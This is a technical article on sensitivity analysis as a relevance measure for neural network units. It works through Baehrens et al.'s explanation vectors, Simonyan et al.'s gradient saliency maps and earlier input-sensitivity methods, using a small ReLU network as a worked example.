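# Sensitivity Analysis as a Relevance Measure for Neural Network Units

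## Units, class scores and gradients

Sensitivity analysis scores the parts of a neural network by how much they matter to one of its outputs. The score is the derivative of the output with respect to the part's value, so a pixel gets a high score if changing it slightly changes the output a lot. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) used such derivatives to explain single predictions of classifiers in general, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used them to mark the pixels that matter to an image classifier. The same derivative can be computed for units inside the network, so the method can score those too.

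### Units and layers

A classifier sorts an input, such as an image, into one of several classes, such as "cat" or "boat". In a feedforward neural network, numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction, from input to output. Each layer consists of units, each of which holds or computes a single number. Many textbooks, including *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026), call a unit a neuron. Each input unit holds part of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Output units give the result. Hidden units lie in between, and a large network has many of them. The value a unit takes for a given input is its activation.

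A hidden unit multiplies the value of each unit that feeds into it by a weight, then adds the products together with a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. Sensitivity analysis is done after training and does not change them.

Most work on image classifiers uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the nonlinear function. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear function, as Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Networks and Backpropagation*, a stack of layers collapses into a plain linear classifier, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Large language models commonly use smoother or more elaborate functions, and Ye lists GELU and SwiGLU among the popular ones. Derivatives work the same way for those,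 but with ReLU a person can do the arithmetic by hand.

A very small network will serve as an example from here on. It has two input units, x1 and x2, three hidden units and one output, S:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- S = 3h1 − h2 + 2h3

For the input x = (2, 1), the sum at h1 is 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so h1 = 1. The sum at h2 is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so h2 = 2. The sum at h3 is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The hidden activations are therefore h = (1, 2, 0), and the output is S = 3 × 1 − 2 + 2 × 0 = 1. Computing a network's values from input to output is called the forward pass.

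### Class scores and class probabilities

A real classifier has one output like S for every class. The raw output for class c is the class score, or logit, written S_c. It can be any number, positive or negative, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest score. To get something that behaves like a probability, most classifiers put the scores through the softmax function:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

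The sum in the denominator runs over all classes, so the class probabilities are positive and add up to one, and each depends on every class's score. Suppose that the small network had a second class with a score of 0. With S = 1, the first class would get a probability of e / (e + 1), or about 0.73. If the second score fell to −1, the first class's probability would rise to about 0.88, although its own score had not changed. This matters for sensitivity analysis because the derivatives of S_c and P_c are different quantities, and the two founding papers chose different ones.

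### One input or the whole data set

Sensitivity analysis is used to identify which units matter to a particular output for a particular input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) frames this problem by giving each input feature a relevance score, a number that expresses how relevant the feature is to the output for one data point. The definition doesn't specify how to compute the score, and sensitivity is only one candidate.

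This is different from asking which features matter on average over a data set, as most methods did before 2009. Feature selection, for example, finds the inputs that help a model predict well across all its training examples, and Baehrens and colleagues noted that the neural network literature on pruning inputs had taken the same "ensemble view". They illustrated the difference with points in a plane, where one class fills a right-angled triangle. Over the whole training set, the two coordinates are equally important for telling the classes apart. Close to either of the triangle's two shorter sides, however, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, and which one depends on the side. Both coordinates matter only along the long side and at the corners.

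Both questions are legitimate. The average helps someone decide which measurements are worth collecting, but it does little to explain why a classifier labelled one particular image "boat". Local scores also carry more information, because one can average them over a data set afterwards but can't recover them from the average.

### From weights to gradients

In a linear model the choice of score is nearly obvious, and Simonyan and colleagues begin there. Let the class score be a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias:

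S_c = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

If pixel i goes up by one, the score changes by exactly wi. This holds whatever the pixel's starting value and whatever the other pixels are. A pixel with a weight of 5 has fifty times the pull of a pixel with a weight of 0.1, and a negative weight pulls the score down. So the size of the weight is a natural measure of importance, at least when the inputs share a scale. (If one input is a mass, switching from kilograms to grams divides its weight by a thousand without changing anything about the model. Pixels do share a scale, which is one reason why images suit the method.)

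In a deep network no single weight connects a pixel to the class score. The pixel acts through many hidden units at once, and its effect depends on what the rest of the image holds. What survives is a local version of the weight. The partial derivative of S with respect to x1, written ∂S/∂x1, is the change in S divided by the change in x1, in the limit of a very small change and with the other inputs held fixed. The list of all these partial derivatives is the gradient. Close to a given input a, the first-order Taylor expansion says that

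S(x) ≈ S(a) + Σ_i (∂S/∂xi)·(xi − ai)

with the derivatives taken at a. This is a linear model again, and the partial derivatives stand where the weights stood. Simonyan and colleagues justify their scores with exactly this step. The sensitivity of an output to a unit is this partial derivative at a given input. Its sign gives the direction in which the output would move and its size gives the rate. When only the rate matters, authors take the absolute value or, as Montavon and colleagues do, the square.

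For the small network at x = (2, 1), the gradient is (2, −4). We can check the first entry by raising x1 from 2 to 2.1. The hidden activations become (1.1, 2.1, 0) and the score S becomes 3.3 − 2.1 = 1.2. S has risen by 0.2 for a change of 0.1 in x1, a rate of 2, which matches the gradient. The second entry is larger in magnitude, so x2 is the more important input here by this measure, and its negative sign means that raising x2 lowers the score.

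The approximation is exact near (2, 1). Units h1 and h2 are positive there and h3 is zero, so the whole network reduces to S = 3(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2x1 − 4x2 + 1. The gradient consists of the weights in that formula. Ye describes a ReLU network in general as a continuous, piecewise affine function, made up of many linear models that each apply in their own region and meet at the borders. The weights change at these borders, where the sum at some hidden unit passes through zero. At x = (0.5, 1), for example, h1 is zero and h3 is positive, so the formula becomes S = −3x1 + x2 + 1.

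| Input | S near that input | Size of ∂S/∂x1 | Size of ∂S/∂x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2x1 − 4x2 + 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.5, 1) | −3x1 + x2 + 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of the two | | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Averaging over these two inputs makes x1 and x2 appear equally important, although they are not equally important at either input. Averaging the signed values is also misleading. Raising x1 increases the score at the first input and decreases it at the second, so the two derivatives, 2 and −3, largely cancel and leave an average of −0.5. Baehrens and colleagues had identified such cancellation as one way a global view hides local peculiarities.

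The derivative does not exist on a border, because ReLU has a kink at zero. This causes little trouble in practice. Simonyan and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting ReLU's derivative to 0 at that point.

### The chain rule and the backward pass

Nudging inputs one at a time is simple, but it does not scale. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so a full gradient would take 3,072 extra forward passes. The step size is also a problem, because a large step no longer gives the local rate of change and a tiny one produces a difference dominated by rounding errors.

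The chain rule avoids all this. If x1 affects h1 and h1 affects S, the rate along that route is the product of the two rates, and if there are several routes, their products add up. In the small network at (2, 1), x1 reaches S by three routes. The product is 3 × 1 through h1 and −1 × 1 through h2. It is zero through h3 because the sum there is −1, so a slight change in x1 leaves the activation at 0. The total is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. The same calculation for x2 gives 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 + 0 = −4.

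A deep network has far too many routes to list. Backpropagation, which computes the derivatives in almost all neural network training, avoids listing them by working from the output back towards the input and reusing earlier results. It starts with the derivative of the output with respect to itself, which is 1. At each step it multiplies the derivative from the previous step by the derivative of the local operation, which Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, summarizes as "upstream × local". Where a value feeds several later units, the algorithm adds the derivatives that come back from them. For a weighted sum, the local derivative is the weight. For ReLU it is 1 if the sum was positive on the forward pass and 0 otherwise, so a ReLU either passes the derivative back unchanged or blocks it.

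A single backward pass yields the derivative of one output with respect to every unit in the network, because the algorithm must compute the derivatives at the hidden units before it reaches the pixels. Sensitivity scores for hidden units therefore require no extra computation. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) use the word in the same way in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, where the derivative at an intermediate variable represents the "sensitivity" of the output to changes in that variable.

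According to Baydin and colleagues, computing the gradient of a single output with a backward pass typically takes two to three times as many operations as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as many, however many inputs there are. In their timings on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, and nudging took about 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because it has to keep the values from the forward pass. Each backward pass also covers only one output, so scores for all the classes of a 1,000-class network take 1,000 passes. Fei-Fei and colleagues recommend nudging for checking that a program computes its gradients correctly.

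Training and sensitivity analysis use the same algorithm to obtain different derivatives. Training uses the derivatives of the network's error with respect to the weights to adjust those weights. Sensitivity analysis keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives of a class score or class probability with respect to the units.

### Other meanings of "saliency"

Many papers call the size of these derivatives "saliency", a word with several other meanings. In vision research, for example, a saliency map marks the places in an image where people look first, and it need not involve a neural network.

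In pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller, saliency is a property of a weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined it as the change in the training error that results from deleting the weight, and estimated it as half the second derivative of the error with respect to the weight, times the weight squared. They left out the first derivative because training ends near a minimum of the error, where the first derivatives are close to zero for every weight. Their measure is an average over the training set. The term is still used this way, for example in *S$^3$* (2026), which extends the measure from single weights to blocks of weights. Montavon and colleagues use the term in yet another sense, for the value of an input as distinct from the output's sensitivity to it.

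In sensitivity analysis, saliency instead means the size of the first derivative of one output with respect to one unit, evaluated at one input.

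## Baehrens et al.: the gradient of the class probability as an explanation

A person can follow the tests that led a decision tree to a label. In the abstract of their 2010 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Baehrens and colleagues call decision trees the only method at the time that could explain single predictions. For other classifiers, they proposed the gradient of a class probability with respect to the input features, which they named an explanation vector. It has one entry per feature, so one can display an image's explanation vector as another image.

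### The definitions and their signs

The definition for any number of classes starts from the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of every class at every point and always picks the most probable one. Let g(x0) be the class it picks at the point x0. The explanation vector, Definition 1 in the paper, is

ζ(x0) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g(x0) | X = x), taken at x = x0

where X stands for the input and Y for its true class. The probability here is that of *not* belonging to the predicted class, which makes the signs easy to misread. A positive entry means that raising the feature makes the predicted class less likely. The whole vector points out of the predicted class, in the direction in which its probability falls fastest.

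For two classes, positive and negative, the authors use a simpler Definition 2. Let p(x) be the model's estimated probability of the positive class. Then

η(x0) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x0

A positive entry of η means that raising the corresponding feature makes the positive class more likely, whichever class the model predicted. ζ equals −η when the model predicts the positive class, because the probability of not being positive is 1 − p, and equals η when the model predicts the negative class.

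The small network from the previous section can serve as an example. At x = (2, 1) its class score is 1 and the gradient of the score is (2, −4). With a second class whose score stays at 0, the probability P of the first class is about 0.73. The derivative of P with respect to the score is P(1 − P), or about 0.20, so the chain rule gives η ≈ (0.39, −0.79). The network predicts the first class here, so ζ ≈ (−0.39, 0.79). (Simonyan and colleagues later left out the probability and differentiated the class score itself.)

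The size of each entry is again a rate of change. The vector η as a whole points in the direction of steepest ascent, so no other step of the same small length raises p as much. In the example, a step of length 0.01 along η raises P by about 0.009, while lowering x2 alone by 0.01 raises it by about 0.008. Baehrens et al. see an advantage here over methods that change one feature at a time, because an explanation vector covers any weighted combination of features.

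Definition 2 suits a Gaussian process classifier, the model that the authors used for their toy triangle and for their main application. Such a classifier compares a new point x with every training point xi through a kernel, a function k(x, xi) that is large when the two are close. It computes a weighted sum f(x) = Σ_i αi·k(x, xi), with one learned weight αi per training point, and a variance v(x) that expresses how uncertain f(x) is. The probability of the positive class is then

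p(x) = Φ( f(x) / √(1 + v(x)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. All of these functions are smooth, so the chain rule gives the gradient exactly. For the common kernel exp(−w·|x − xi|²), the derivative of f with respect to feature j is

∂f/∂xj = −2w Σ_i αi·k(x, xi)·(xj − xij)

The gradient of f is therefore a sum of vectors, one for each training point, that point towards training points with positive weights and away from those with negative weights, and distant training points add very little to the sum.

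### A surrogate for classifiers that give only labels

Many classifiers do not output a probability. A support vector machine, for example, computes a score whose sign gives the label, and the derivative of that score can be misleading. With a kernel like the one above, the score approaches zero away from the training data. Suppose the negative examples lie to the left of the positive ones on a line. To the right of the positive cluster, the score falls as x increases, so its derivative is negative, which wrongly suggests that the negative class lies further to the right.

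Baehrens and colleagues avoid this by imitating the classifier with a second model that does have a probability, and differentiating the imitation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original classifier on the training points and record the labels it assigns. These need not be the true labels.
2. Build a Parzen window model from them. It places a Gaussian bump of width σ on each training point. The estimated probability of class c at x is the total height at x of the bumps on points labelled c, divided by the total height of all the bumps there.
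3. Choose σ so that the model disagrees with the original classifier on as few data points as possible.
4. At the point z to be explained, differentiate the model's probability that z does not belong to the class that the original classifier gave it.

The paper writes the result of the last step, Definition 3, as a long fraction of sums. It rearranges into something easier to read:

ζ̂(z) = q(1 − q)·(m_other − m_own) / σ²

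Here q is the Parzen model's probability for z's own class. The vector m_own is the average position of the training points labelled with that class, weighted by the height of their bumps at z, and m_other is the same average for the remaining points. So the explanation vector points from the nearby members of z's own class towards the nearest members of the others. Its length depends strongly on q. With one training point of z's class at 0, one of the other class at 2 and σ = 1, the length is 0.5 at z = 1, halfway between them, 0.21 at z = 0 and 0.04 at z = −1.

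The original classifier enters this formula only through its labels. As Baehrens et al. point out, if two classifiers agree on all the labels, their explanations are identical. This holds even if one is a support vector machine and the other is a neural network that uses the features quite differently between the training points. The surrogate is therefore acceptable for finding where the border between the classes runs, but not for studying what happens inside a particular network.

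A low rate of disagreement is also limited evidence, since two models can assign the same labels and still have very different gradients. In an appendix, Baehrens and colleagues fitted Parzen models with three different widths σ to one support vector machine. The width that best reproduced its predictions gave useful vectors at the class borders but zero vectors inside the classes. A larger width also gave nonzero vectors inside the classes, and these pointed towards the other class. With a width that was too large, only two directions remained, and some vectors pointed the wrong way. Baehrens and colleagues suggest that a width above the best-fitting one may be more useful in practice, so the user has to choose a width, and that choice changes the explanation.

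### Iris flowers and handwritten digits

Baehrens et al. first tested the surrogate on a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, each described by the length and width of its petals and sepals. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from a single class combining *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. They trained a k-nearest-neighbour classifier on 100 flowers. It labels a flower by a vote among the four most similar training flowers, and the outcome of a vote changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. The classifier made 3 mistakes on the training flowers and 4 on the 50 test flowers. The best Parzen model had a 3% error in reproducing the classifier's labels.

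Petal length and petal width mattered most. The explanations differed between the two species in the combined class because setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and virginica has larger ones. These opposite effects would partly cancel in an average over the class. The example is easy, though, because anyone can check the answer by plotting the four measurements.

Baehrens et al. also used images of handwritten digits, which had 256 features instead of four because each image was 16 × 16 pixels. They trained a support vector machine on 100 digits to separate twos from eights and tested it on another 100. It made no errors on the training digits and misclassified 5% of the test digits. The Parzen model's predictions differed from the support vector machine's on 2% of the test digits.

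To make the explanation vectors easier to read, Baehrens et al. moved each digit in equal steps along its vector, without recomputing the vector, and displayed the resulting images. For some twos, the vector marked the strokes needed to turn the digit into an eight, and adding them produced something like an eight. For others, it also marked strokes to remove. One training image was a plain dash mislabeled as a two, and its vector still showed sensible additions and removals.

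Many digits did not change class. Some eights never turned into twos, which Baehrens et al. attribute to their position deep inside the cloud of eights. The vectors were also less pronounced on the test digits than on the training digits. Baehrens et al. evaluated the vectors only by visually inspecting selected examples. The vectors often contain recognisable strokes, but because they come from the Parzen model, they don't show whether the support vector machine relied on those strokes.

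### Mutagenic compounds

The most substantial experiment concerned drug discovery, where chemists want to know whether a compound causes mutations in DNA and which part of it is responsible. The authors had results for 6,512 compounds from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test for whether a compound causes mutations. They described each compound by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurred in it. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and used Definition 2 to compute an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512, without a surrogate. The classifier had an area under the curve of 84%, meaning it would rank a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

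Kazius, McGuire and Bursi had already published a list of toxicophores, substructures that make a compound mutagenic, and of detoxifying substructures that counteract them. The model had no access to this list. Ten of the toxicophores and five of the detoxifying substructures were among the 142 features. Baehrens et al. ranked all the features by their average derivative over the test compounds.

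| Features | Usual sign of the derivative | Rank out of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine known toxicophores | Positive | 19 on average |
| Aromatic nitrosamine, the tenth | Mostly near zero | 81 |
| Five detoxifying substructures | Negative | 138 on average |

A random order would give an average rank of about 71, so the agreement is strong. Five features at the very bottom of the ranking would average 140. Baehrens et al. attribute the one failure to the rarity of aromatic nitrosamine in the data, which left the model little chance to learn its effect. The results held on ten further random splits of the compounds.

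This ranking is a global average, so it is weak evidence of whether the vectors explain individual compounds. The results for steroids are a better test. An epoxide, a small ring that contains an oxygen atom, usually makes a compound mutagenic, but laboratory work from 1983 had shown that it does not have this effect in steroids. Among the test compounds that contain an epoxide, the derivative for it was positive in almost all the non-steroids and just below zero in almost all the steroids. A statistical test for a difference between the two distributions gave a p-value of 0.00, compared with 0.12 when Baehrens and colleagues compared randomly chosen compounds with the rest as a control. A second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to have less effect in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature, so the method may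 have produced a new hypothesis.

These results are the best evidence in the paper, but I have two reservations. First, they test the model and the explanation method together, so a worse model would have given less chemically sensible explanations even with the same formula. Second, the features are whole-number counts, such as the number of epoxide rings in a molecule, while the derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. Baehrens et al. infer from the positive derivatives that adding a toxicophore would raise the predicted probability. That is plausible for a smooth model, but if the function curves, the slope at the starting point may not predict the effect of a full step.

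### Zero gradients and misleading directions

Baehrens et al. describe a case where their method fails. Three clusters of points lie side by side in a plane. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, so only the horizontal coordinate matters. The probability of the middle cluster's class is highest at the cluster's centre, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a maximum. The explanation vector there is therefore zero in both coordinates, although the classifier depends entirely on the horizontal one. This failure is awkward because the most typical examples lie at the centre of a cluster.

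Their remedy uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. When the first derivatives are zero, the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion determine how the probability changes near the point. The eigenvector of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which the probability of leaving the class grows fastest. For example, suppose this probability is 1 − exp(−x1²), which does not depend on x2. Its gradient at the origin is (0, 0). Its Hessian there has a 2 in the entry for x1 and zeros elsewhere, so the leading eigenvector lies along x1 and correctly identifies the relevant feature. The eigenvector does not show whether the feature's effect is positive or negative, because moving 0.5 in either direction along x1 raises the probability from 0 to 0.22.

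The Hessian is much larger than the gradient, with 65,536 entries for a digit of 256 pixels. It also doesn't help where the probability is completely flat, because all the derivatives are zero there. In a two-class ReLU network, the scores are linear within each region, so if the gradient of the probability is exactly zero at a point inside a region, the probability is constant throughout that region. Nearly flat probabilities are also common, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes with the input, an effect called saturation. For flat regions, Baehrens and colleagues recommend a Parzen model with wide bumps, which works for points not too far from a border. They left methods that use the distance to the border for future work and expected them to need a lot of computation.

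Far from the training data, a Gaussian process's predicted probability p returns to 0.5, which reflects ignorance. If a point lies near the edge of the data and its prediction is negative (p below 0.5), moving outwards into empty space raises p. The explanation vector therefore points away from all the data, including the positive examples. This happened in a corner of Baehrens et al.'s triangle plot. The vectors there were too short to see at their true length, and the authors conclude that the problem does not affect the search for the features with the largest derivatives. But it matters if all the vectors are rescaled to the same length, as the authors did in one plot to show the directions.

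Baehrens and colleagues repeatedly stress that the gradient explains the model, which may be wrong. When they fitted a linear model to the triangle, the explanation vectors accurately described a poor classifier. A single outlier in the training data can also distort the model nearby, which affects the derivatives more than the predictions. To reduce this effect, they suggest averaging the gradients over a small box around the point being explained.

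### Sensitivity analysis before 2010

Baehrens et al. explain the predictions of Gaussian process classifiers, a nearest-neighbour rule and a support vector machine, and they score only input features, not hidden units. Definition 2 applies without change to a neural network that outputs a probability, but they did not try it on one. By then, other researchers had been computing the derivatives of neural networks with respect to their inputs for more than fifteen years, mostly to find out which inputs a network did not need.

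Baehrens and colleagues describe their vectors as "similar in spirit" to sensitivity analysis and trace the idea to statistics, where an influence function measures how much an estimated parameter changes when one data point is removed, which helps to find outliers. An explanation vector instead describes what happens when a data point moves and the model stays fixed. Research on expert systems came closer to this. In 1992 Suermondt measured, for each case, how much the conclusions of a probabilistic expert system changed when one piece of evidence was left out. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko did something similar for individual predictions of several kinds of classifier, including neural networks. The abstract's claim that only decision trees could explain single decisions is therefore not quite right. Leaving a feature out requires either retraining the model without it or choosing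 a neutral value to replace it, but a gradient requires neither.

In an early application to neural networks, *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis*, Takenaga, Abe and colleagues at Hitachi (1990) reduced the inputs of a network that recognised digits from 12 measured features. For each digit, they varied one feature over its range while holding the others at their average values. If this never changed which output was largest, they marked the feature as redundant for that digit. They then deleted the features that were redundant for almost all the digits, retrained the network and repeated the procedure. The network ended up with 8 features and recognised digits at least as well as before. However, when they started two networks from different random weights, both lost features 4, 10 and 12, but one also lost feature 7 and the other feature 2. A feature that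 one trained network can do without may therefore still be useful for the task.

Zurada and colleagues used sensitivity analysis for the same purpose in 1994. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) list this work with several other 1990s studies under what they call the partial derivatives method. The method computes the derivative of each output with respect to each input at every example in a data set, then summarises the values, for instance by their mean. It therefore already produced, as an intermediate step, the individual derivatives that Baehrens and colleagues later read as explanations. Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs first so that they share a scale. A rival approach used the size of the weights leading out of each input instead of derivatives, and the survey *Feature Saliency Measures* contrasts the two as separate philosophies.

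Brain imaging researchers wanted to see the results as well as rank them. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, trained networks on 64 brain scans from eight people to predict what each person was doing during the scan. Their "saliency map" scored each of 34,863 points in the brain by how much the training error would change if the network lost that input. For a task with rapid eye movements, the largest cluster was in the visual cortex, and for a finger-movement task the map highlighted the area that controls movement. Both findings agreed with earlier analyses. Unlike the later saliency maps for images, this map describes the whole training set and measures a change in error.

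Kjems and others later introduced a "sensitivity map" that does use the derivative of the output. According to Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, the score of input i is

s_i = average over the data of (∂f/∂xi)²

where f is the classifier's output or its logarithm. Squaring prevents cancellation but discards the sign. For the two inputs to the small network in the previous section, where the gradients were (2, −4) and (−3, 1), the scores are 6.5 for x1 and 8.5 for x2. They do not reveal that x1 and x2 pushed the output in opposite directions both times.

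Koyamada and colleagues recover this information by finding the single direction in input space to which the classifier is most sensitive on average. This direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix whose entry for inputs i and j is the average of (∂f/∂xi)·(∂f/∂xj). For the small network it is about (0.64, −0.77), and the opposite signs show that the two inputs have opposite effects on the output. They tested the method on a network trained to recognise noisy artificial digits. Their map gave one sign to strokes that a digit must have and the other to strokes that it must lack, while the squared map did not distinguish the two.

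Averages over a data set are still used. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) defines a feature's importance as its mean squared sensitivity, but notes that this number gives little information about how the sensitivity varies across the input space. It adds curves that describe the distribution. The older method's name, sensitivity analysis, is now applied to the local method. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) define sensitivity analysis as the squared partial derivative at a single input and credit it to work on neural networks from 1995 and 2003. Klaus-Robert Müller, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote the paper on explanation vectors.

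## Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman: saliency maps for image classifiers

Baehrens and colleagues never applied their gradient to a neural network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, of the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, did so in 2013 with a network that recognised 1,000 classes of object. They cite the explanation vector as a similar technique, but differentiated the class score instead of the class probability and used the result to find objects in photographs.

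Their network was convolutional, a design that exploits the layout of an image. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below, and the weights for that patch form a filter. The layer applies the same filter at every position, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Max-pooling layers shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small block. The network ends in fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, and the last of these layers computes the class scores.

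Simonyan and colleagues trained the network on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, ILSVRC-2013. Its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images, and its top five predictions missed the correct class for 17.7%. This was a good classifier for its time, slightly better than AlexNet, which had made convolutional networks famous a year earlier with error rates of 40.7% and 18.2%.

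### Computing a saliency map

The procedure takes an image and a class, and returns one number per pixel:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class c. For their illustrations, the authors chose the class with the highest score.
2. Start a backward pass from S_c. This gives the derivative of S_c with respect to every input value.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. A colour pixel has three input values, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest of its three absolute derivatives.
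5. Do the same for ten versions of the image and average the ten maps.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the formula

M_ij = max over q of |∂S_c/∂I_ijq|

where I_ijq is the value of colour channel q at row i and column j. If the three derivatives at a pixel are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, its saliency is 0.5. Displayed as a grey-scale image, M is the saliency map.

Because the map shows the absolute value of the gradient, making a bright pixel lighter could either raise or lower the score. Losing the sign is reasonable for photographs, since a black dog on snow and a white dog on a dark carpet may need opposite changes at the same edge to raise the score, and few users would care about the direction. Taking the maximum over the colour channels is a convention, and a sum would have worked as well.

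Networks of the time classified an image by averaging their predictions over ten sub-images, typically the four corners and the centre of the photograph and their mirror images. Simonyan and colleagues averaged saliency maps in the same way, which is why step 5 uses ten versions. They emphasise that a map needs only one backward pass, but this is true of a single sub-image, and the averaged maps they display took ten. They take absolute values before averaging, so derivatives with opposite signs in different sub-images do not cancel.

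Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman justify saliency maps with the first-order Taylor expansion, in which the derivatives take the place of a linear model's weights. They also interpret the most salient pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. To move the score by a small amount d through pixel i alone, one has to change the pixel by d/|wi|, where wi is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. In the small network from the first section, where the gradient at (2, 1) is (2, −4), raising S by 0.2 requires either increasing x1 by 0.1 or decreasing x2 by 0.05.

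Simonyan and colleagues also expect such pixels to lie on the object, but this does not follow from the mathematics. A classifier that recognised boats by the water around them would have large derivatives in the water, and its saliency map would correctly highlight that water. Whether the bright pixels fall on the object depends on the trained network, so Simonyan and colleagues needed an experiment to find out.

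### The backward pass through convolution, ReLU and max-pooling

A backward pass through a convolutional network needs a rule for each of three operations.

Derivatives pass back through a convolution by another convolution, with the filter reversed. For example, a filter with weights (2, −1) sliding along a row of inputs gives y1 = 2x1 − x2 and y2 = 2x2 − x3. The input x2 has weight −1 in y1 and 2 in y2. If the derivatives at y1 and y2 are 1 and 3, the derivative at x2 is −1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 5, which uses the weights in the opposite order from the forward pass. In two dimensions, the filter is flipped both vertically and horizontally.

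As before, the ReLU passes the derivative if its input was positive on the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. Max-pooling sends the whole derivative to the unit that had the largest activation in its block, and zero to the others. If a block holds the activations 1, 5, 2 and 4.9, the unit with activation 5 receives the whole derivative, even though a slightly different image might have put the 4.9 ahead of it.

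These rules are nearly the same as those of the "deconvolutional network", or DeconvNet, that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used the same year in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to see which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation in a hidden feature map, so they set every other activation in the layer to zero and sent the remaining one down through the DeconvNet. At each layer, the DeconvNet undoes the pooling, rectifies the signal and applies the filters in reverse, until it reaches the pixels. It undoes the pooling using "switches" that record where the maximum of each block was on the forward pass.

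Simonyan and colleagues compared the DeconvNet with the gradient computation operation by operation. The DeconvNet's reversed filters match the gradient's rule for convolution, and its switches match the rule for max-pooling. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient computation passes the backward signal only if the forward input was positive, while the DeconvNet keeps the positive values of the backward signal and sets the rest to zero. Zeiler and Fergus chose this rule so that the reconstructed activations would be non-negative, as activations after a ReLU always are.

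In the small network, for example, the sums at the three hidden units are 1, 2 and −1 when x = (2, 1). The derivatives passed back to these units from S are the output weights, 3, −1 and 2.

| Rule at the ReLU | Passed back at h1 | at h2 | at h3 | Result at (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: keep if the forward sum was positive | 3 | −1 | 0 | (2, −4) |
| DeconvNet: keep if the backward signal is positive | 3 | 0 | 2 | (1, −1) |
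| Both conditions | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, −3) |

The DeconvNet's rule discards h2, which was active and lowered the score, but keeps h3, which was inactive and could not have affected it. Only the gradient correctly predicts how a small change in x1 or x2 would affect the score, and only it makes x2 the more important input. The last row shows guided backpropagation, a later hybrid of the two rules.

The DeconvNet also depends less on the image. Apart from the size of the starting activation, the image affects the DeconvNet's result only through the pooling switches, whereas the gradient depends on both the switches and which ReLUs the image turned on. Simonyan and colleagues call the gradient a generalisation of the DeconvNet because it can be computed for a unit in any layer, including the fully connected ones. This describes its scope fairly, but the two methods give different values wherever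 a network has ReLUs.

### Class images

The paper's other technique uses the same derivatives to make an image from nothing. It looks for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily to penalise extreme ones. The search starts from an image of zeros and repeatedly moves the pixels along the gradient while the weights stay fixed. The authors then add the average training image, because the network had learned from images with that average subtracted. Erhan and colleagues had introduced this kind of search in 2009 for networks trained without labels. The resulting picture shows several aspects of a class's appearance at once. It describes what the network has learned about the class in general, so it does not explain the classification of any particular photograph.

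### Class score or class probability

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman explain why they prefer the class score to the probability P_c when they discuss class images. A search that maximises P_c can succeed by lowering the scores of other classes, without making the image look more like class c. They tried maximising P_c, and the images were less clear. They then used the score for saliency maps too, without a separate argument. The choice is harder for saliency maps because they are meant to explain a classification, which is a choice between classes.

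The two gradients are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k). The derivative of the last term is the average of the score gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, so

∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k

Since ∇P_c = P_c ∇log P_c, it follows that

∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

The probabilities add up to one, so the same expression can also take the form

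∇P_c = P_c Σ_{k≠c} P_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k)

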